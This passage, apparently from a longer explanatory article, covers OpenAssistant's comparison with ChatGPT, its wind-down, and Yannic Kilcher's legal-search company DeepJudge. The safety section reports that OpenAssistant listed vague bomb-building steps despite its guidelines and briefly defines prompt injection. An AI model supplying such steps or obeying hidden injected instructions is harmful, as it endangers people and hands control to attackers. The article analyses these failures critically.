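Köpf and colleagues compared OpenAssistant's 12-billion-weight Pythia model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They took 22 prompts from the lottery, had each model answer each one once, and asked people to choose the better answer. The survey hid the models' names and shuffled the order. The 348 submissions contained 7,042 comparisons, of which 16.4% were ties. OpenAssistant won 48.3% of the rest, with a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points.

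This looks close to a draw, but the result varied greatly from question to question:

| Question | OpenAssistant's share of wins |
|---|---|
| How to summon something with a ritual | 95% |
| Rating a painkiller from 1 to 10 | 84% |
| Joe Biden or Joe Rogan in a street fight | 73% |
| How to build a bomb | 72% |
| Why Shakespeare is still famous | 50% |
| Finding an error in a short program | 11% |
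| Resources for learning Russian | 11% |
| Consequences of time travel | 8% |

OpenAssistant did best where ChatGPT declined to answer. ChatGPT refused to discuss the bomb or the street fight and would not rate the painkiller. Heise likewise attributed the close result partly to ChatGPT's greater censorship. On the programming question, ChatGPT found the actual error, while OpenAssistant blamed the indentation. Without the bomb, fight and painkiller questions, OpenAssistant's share of wins falls to 44%. Without all six questions on which it won more than 70%, the share falls to 34%, although removing only a model's best results necessarily lowers its share.

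The margin of error is also misleading because it reflects the large number of votes, which concern only 22 prompts. A different set of prompts could easily have produced a different winner. The project recruited voters on social media and on its own Discord server, where people were likely to sympathise with it and might have recognised ChatGPT by its refusals. Finally, the Pythia model had trained on both OpenAssistant's data and Stanford's Alpaca examples, which a language model had generated, so its performance cannot be credited to the volunteers' data alone.

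Köpf and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at NeurIPS in December 2023. In the abstract of the conference version, they no longer mention the comparison with ChatGPT. They make a smaller claim, more relevant to a dataset, that models trained on the data consistently outperformed their base models on standard benchmarks.

### Safety

The answer about the bomb also shows a safety problem, because OpenAssistant advised against building one but then listed some steps. The steps were too vague to be of much use, but the project's guidelines required volunteers to discourage and refuse requests for illegal content. Köpf and colleagues reported that their models followed the guidelines with "a high degree of consistency". This answer did not, and voters preferred it to ChatGPT's refusal by 219 to 86. Human preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to safety unless the people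 ranking replies apply safety rules as well as their own taste.

Köpf and colleagues acknowledged that harmful messages might remain in the data and that the models could state falsehoods, behave unsafely and be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model's behaviour. They recommended the models for academic research only, but the public could chat with one on the project's website from the day of the release. Köpf and colleagues thought that developers could add further filters to a running chatbot. Their co-author Oliver Stanley (2023) announced in *open assistant release* that the website would soon use a safety tool called blade2blade.

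### The end of the project

By autumn 2023 the project had gone quiet. In a GitHub post titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a user called JuliaBonita criticised its leaders for leaving supporters without news. JuliaBonita had admired Kilcher's videos but felt betrayed because he had promised a revolution and then failed to explain what was going wrong. A contributor replied that the team were volunteers with jobs and lives, and that Kilcher had posted an update on Discord on 28 September. JuliaBonita answered that very few of the project's supporters read its Discord server. The complaint was fair, since the project had recruited through YouTube.

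Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a video on 24 October. His reasons, as Willison summarises them in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, were that other teams were already training on the data and that the project could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams. A team member was blunter in the GitHub discussion, writing that the founders all had other obligations and too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

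The team closed the public chatbot but left the models available for download. These include later versions built on Llama 2 and Falcon, and models that had gone through all three training stages, according to LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Because Meta's licence did not allow the team to directly publish its models based on the first LLaMA, the team released files that produce a working model only when combined with Meta's original weights. The licence for the code and conversations permits commercial use.

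On 24 December 2023, Köpf set up OpenAssistant's last dataset, *oasst2*, on Hugging Face. It contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees, collected between 16 January and 5 November. It has 2,886 more complete trees than the April release.

Kilcher told the Super Data Science Podcast that he considers the data the project's main success, since "other people can train models too". Researchers started using it within weeks of the first release. Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a family of chatbots called Guanaco on it for *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning large models with little memory. They found that about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a much larger collection of instructions.

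## DeepJudge and Kilcher's present work

DeepJudge makes software that searches a law firm's own documents and uses them to answer questions or carry out tasks. Kilcher, Paulina Grnarova, Kevin Roth and Florian Schmidt, all with doctorates from ETH Zurich, founded it in Zurich in 2021. startup.ch's *DeepJudge AG* dates the foundation to January, but on 31 March the four were still planning to incorporate, according to *CHF 40,000 for startups developing automation for legal workflow* (2021) by Venture Kick, a Swiss programme that funds new companies. Thomas Hofmann, in whose laboratory Kilcher had worked, was an adviser.

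Grnarova is the chief executive, and Kilcher has been chief technology officer from the start. Roth, who had worked with Kilcher on detecting manipulated images, was initially chief data scientist and later became chief operating officer. Schmidt was head of research and still appeared as a co-founder in venture.ch's *Harnessing AI to help legal professionals* (2022), but company announcements from 2024 on name only the other three.

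DeepJudge often describes its founders as former Google search engineers. Grnarova was more specific in presentation slides, listing research posts at Google Brain for herself and Roth and at Google AI Language for Kilcher. The slides also advertise his channel as the world's largest on machine learning.

### From document processing to search

The company's first product was a platform for processing legal documents. It could find and extract information, black out names and other sensitive details, add data from outside sources and search for related documents. Venture Kick's *DeepJudge wins CHF 150,000 to advance its AI-powered legal document processing platform* (2021) called it "a generation ahead" of Europe's leading legal platforms, but gave no measurements. The company had 12 staff at the time.

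Customers often asked for help with a particular problem. The founders told venture.ch that such requests tempted them as researchers, but they had to concentrate on products they could sell internationally. They settled on search. *DeepJudge*, a project report for Gebert Rüf Stiftung, a Swiss foundation that had given the company a grant, states that the search engine Knowledge Search was ready for general use and that the team had grown to 16. *DeepJudge ranks third at the Top100 Swiss Startup Award 2025* (Dubacher, 2025) reports that the first client, the Swiss law firm Homburger, signed up in September 2023.

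The product addresses a common problem in large law firms, where information about past work is hard to find. A lawyer drafting a contract wants to know what colleagues agreed in similar cases, but the signed contract may be in the document management system, an earlier draft on a shared drive, and the reason for a concession in an old email. Grnarova said in Legal IT Insider's *DeepJudge raises $10.7m seed funding and launches gen AI Knowledge Assistant* that lawyers often start from scratch, struggle to find the right colleague or spend hours writing complicated keyword searches.

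### How the software answers a question

One of DeepJudge's sample questions is "How have we negotiated MAC clauses for private equity buyers?" A MAC (material adverse change) clause lets a buyer withdraw if the company it is buying deteriorates seriously before the sale is complete.

The software prepares for such questions by building an index. According to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, it connects to the law firm's document systems, email archives and intranet. It copies the text of each document and details such as the client and the date, but leaves the files where they are. It then sorts the documents by legal type, detects near-duplicates and converts the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings.

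The index also keeps each document's access rights, including ethical walls, which stop lawyers on one case from seeing documents on another when the clients' interests conflict. A search must return only documents that the user already has permission to open.

When the lawyer asks about MAC clauses, the software combines a keyword search with a semantic search, which compares embeddings. DeepJudge calls its method for combining them Colinear and keeps the details to itself. An invented example shows why both kinds of search are useful:

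| Document (invented) | Contains "MAC" | Similar meaning | Lawyer has access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract with a "material adverse effect" clause | No | Yes | Yes | Near the top |
| Earlier draft of that contract | No | Yes | Yes | Hidden as a near-duplicate |
| Email explaining a MAC clause to a client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near the top |
| Invoice for Mac computers | Yes | No | Yes | Near the bottom |
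| Contract drafted for a rival bidder | Yes | Yes | No | Not shown |

A keyword search for "MAC" would miss a signed contract that uses a different term for the same thing. Semantic search would find the contract, but it is less reliable than keyword search for exact names and reference numbers.

The lawyer can read the results directly or have a language model answer the question from them. With the second option, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software gives the model the question and the retrieved passages, and the model writes an answer with references to the documents. The model needs no training on the firm's files, and the lawyer can check each reference. Sacra reports that firms can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

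The answer can be only as good as the search. Grnarova writes in *The Future of Legal AI is Here* that if a system cannot find the right piece of knowledge, "every subsequent step breaks down". Negative answers are especially risky. If a lawyer asks whether the firm has ever accepted a certain clause and the search finds nothing, the firm may never have accepted it, the search may have missed the contract, or the contract may be behind an ethical wall.

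DeepJudge says that it neither uploads nor downloads data. That may be true of the files, but according to Sacra the index contains a copy of their text, so a firm must protect the index as carefully as the originals. In Microsoft's *DeepJudge brings scalable AI to CMS Switzerland for legal search* (2026), the managing partner of the law firm CMS Switzerland says that storing data in Switzerland helped convince the firm. DeepJudge also offers a version that firms can run on their own computers.

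### Assistants and workflows

In June 2024, DeepJudge launched its Knowledge Assistant, which writes answers from search results. A few months later it added Workflows, which let a firm link steps such as searching, classifying, extracting, comparing and summarising. For the MAC question, a workflow could retrieve the clauses, extract the exceptions in each, compare them and draft an email to the client.

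In 2024 Grnarova told Legal IT Insider that the legal market expected too much of generative AI. She thought it should work alongside people rather than take over whole tasks from trained professionals. DeepJudge now also promotes AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own.

DeepJudge's latest major addition is SuperSearch, which extracts facts from many documents at once and turns them into categories lawyers can filter. In the announcement, *DeepJudge Launches SuperSearch, Bringing Unprecedented Cross-Matter Intelligence to Legal Teams* (2026), an innovation manager at the US law firm ArentFox Schiff says a partner had asked for a tool to search years of opinions from local lawyers, and that the partner, when shown SuperSearch, said it was exactly that tool.

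### Funding, customers and evidence

DeepJudge's funding has grown quickly since the two Swiss grants:

| Date | Amount | Investors or funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CHF 150,000 | Venture Kick |
| May 2021 | CHF 150,000 | Gebert Rüf Stiftung |
| June 2024 | $10.7 million | Coatue (lead), Gokul Rajaram, Thomas Dübendorfer, Daniel Sauter, Felix Ehrat |
| November 2025 | $41.2 million | Felicis (lead), Coatue |

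Venture Kick's *DeepJudge secures USD 10.7M in oversubscribed Seed round to revolutionize legal search* (2024) names the 2024 investors. Some reports round the 2025 sum to $42 million, but the company and Bloomberg Law's *DeepJudge Raises $41 Million to Bolster Legal Research Platform* (2025) give $41.2 million. Sacra estimates that the investors valued the company at about $300 million before their investment. The founders had not been eager to spend time on investors. A partner at Felicis says she flew to Zurich and told them that she just "happened to be in town".

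DeepJudge announced Freshfields, one of London's leading law firms, as a customer alongside its 2025 funding round. Legal IT Insider's *DeepJudge raises $41.2m Series A + announces Freshfields as a customer* (2025) also lists Holland & Knight, Cozen O'Connor and ArentFox Schiff in the United States, and Schoenherr in Central and Eastern Europe. Earlier customers include Homburger, Lenz & Staehelin, CMS Switzerland and Gunderson Dettmer.

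In September 2025 DeepJudge had about 30 employees. Ten were in the United States, twice as many as at the start of the year. That month the company came third in the Top100 Swiss Startup Award. A jury of 100 investors and technology experts chooses the winners for their promise as businesses, so the award doesn't show how well the software works.

Most of the performance figures come from the company. It says revenue grew by more than 500% in the year before the 2025 round, but did not publish the revenue itself. It also says 80 to 90% of users at its customers are active. Dubacher reports that four out of five Homburger lawyers used the search in their daily work. According to Sacra, large firms report saving more than 65 billable hours per user each year, but it does not name the firms or explain how they measured this.

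The best outside evidence is a survey in which SKILLS.law asks senior knowledge and innovation staff at large law firms which products they would recommend. DeepJudge says it came first in 2025 and 2026. That ranking suggests that customers like the product, but the survey does not measure how often the search finds the right documents. If 20 old contracts contain a clause and the search finds 15, a lawyer may be satisfied with those and never learn of the other five. An independent test would need a collection in which experts had already identified every relevant document, and law firms have good reasons not to share their files.

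### Competition and partnerships in 2026

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal, a set of more than 20 legal skills for its AI assistant Copilot. It can suggest changes to a contract in Word, track obligations across many agreements, and draft from approved precedents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Ambrogi (2026) points out in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all launched legal products since May.

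Microsoft had a strong position even before the launch. The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) surveyed more than 500 law firms with 140,000 lawyers in 2026. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, reports that 94% were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. These are the shares using or exploring each product:

| Product | All firms | Firms with 700 or more lawyers |
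|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 88% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 44% | 64% |
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 44% | 43% |
| Harvey | 43% | 84% |
| Legora | 16% | 47% |

Ambrogi's article does not mention DeepJudge, so the survey is useful for understanding DeepJudge's competition but not its market share. Ambrogi also reports that the two products most often in testing, at 91% and 80% of firms, both came from iManage, which makes a document management system used by many law firms. Those percentages cannot refer to all the firms in the survey, because the same list has 68% testing Claude, more than the 44% using or exploring it. But they do suggest that companies that already store lawyers' documents are adding their own AI.

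DeepJudge has responded by supplying search to the larger products. Thomson Reuters (2025) announced a partnership in October 2025. According to its *CoCounsel Legal and DeepJudge integration*, lawyers can now search their firm's files from within CoCounsel and attach up to ten of them to a session. In April 2026 the consultancy arm of Epiq (2026), a legal services company, became a partner to help law firms adopt AI that uses their own knowledge. A partnership with Harvey (2026) followed in May. DeepJudge's search also works inside Copilot, and Microsoft named DeepJudge a partner for Copilot for Legal.

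Under their partnership, DeepJudge supplies past documents to Harvey, and work produced in Harvey goes back into DeepJudge's index, according to EIN Presswire's *DeepJudge and Harvey Partner to Power AI Agents with Institutional Intelligence* (2026). This keeps the index up to date, but a mistake that a lawyer overlooks in an AI-written contract could later be treated as the firm's own precedent. Coatue has invested in both companies.

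These partnerships give DeepJudge, a small company, access to far more lawyers than its own sales staff could reach. They also make it dependent on companies that may do the search themselves. Microsoft is in the strongest position to do so because it owns Copilot, SharePoint and the Azure cloud service that DeepJudge runs on. Sacra lists competition from such bundled products among DeepJudge's main risks.

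DeepJudge was built to search documents scattered across many systems, and that scattering is also its best protection. Large firms use systems from several competing suppliers, each of which has more reason to improve search in its own system than in a rival's. An independent company can search them all and supply the results to whichever assistant the firm prefers. This is most useful to a firm with thousands of lawyers and decades of files, and much less useful to a small one that keeps everything in SharePoint.

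### Kilcher's current role

The SuperSearch announcement of 24 March 2026 is the latest dated source confirming that Kilcher is DeepJudge's chief technology officer. In it he says that the company has "fundamentally rethought what search should do" and that lawyers can refine their results with "no manual review, tagging, or setup required". The second claim is plausible for preparing the documents, but lawyers still have to check the results before relying on them. Stanford CodeX's *DeepJudge*, a directory entry last reviewed in July 2026, lists the company as active and based in Zurich but does not name its staff.

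In an undated staff interview with DeepJudge, Kilcher says he makes YouTube videos about AI research when he is not working. He also says that the structure of law firms prevents fast progress, although he has found the people in them surprisingly open to new ideas. He advises law firm leaders to treat technology as a way to help staff do their best work, not as a cost to keep down. The most recent papers in his bibliography are from 2023.
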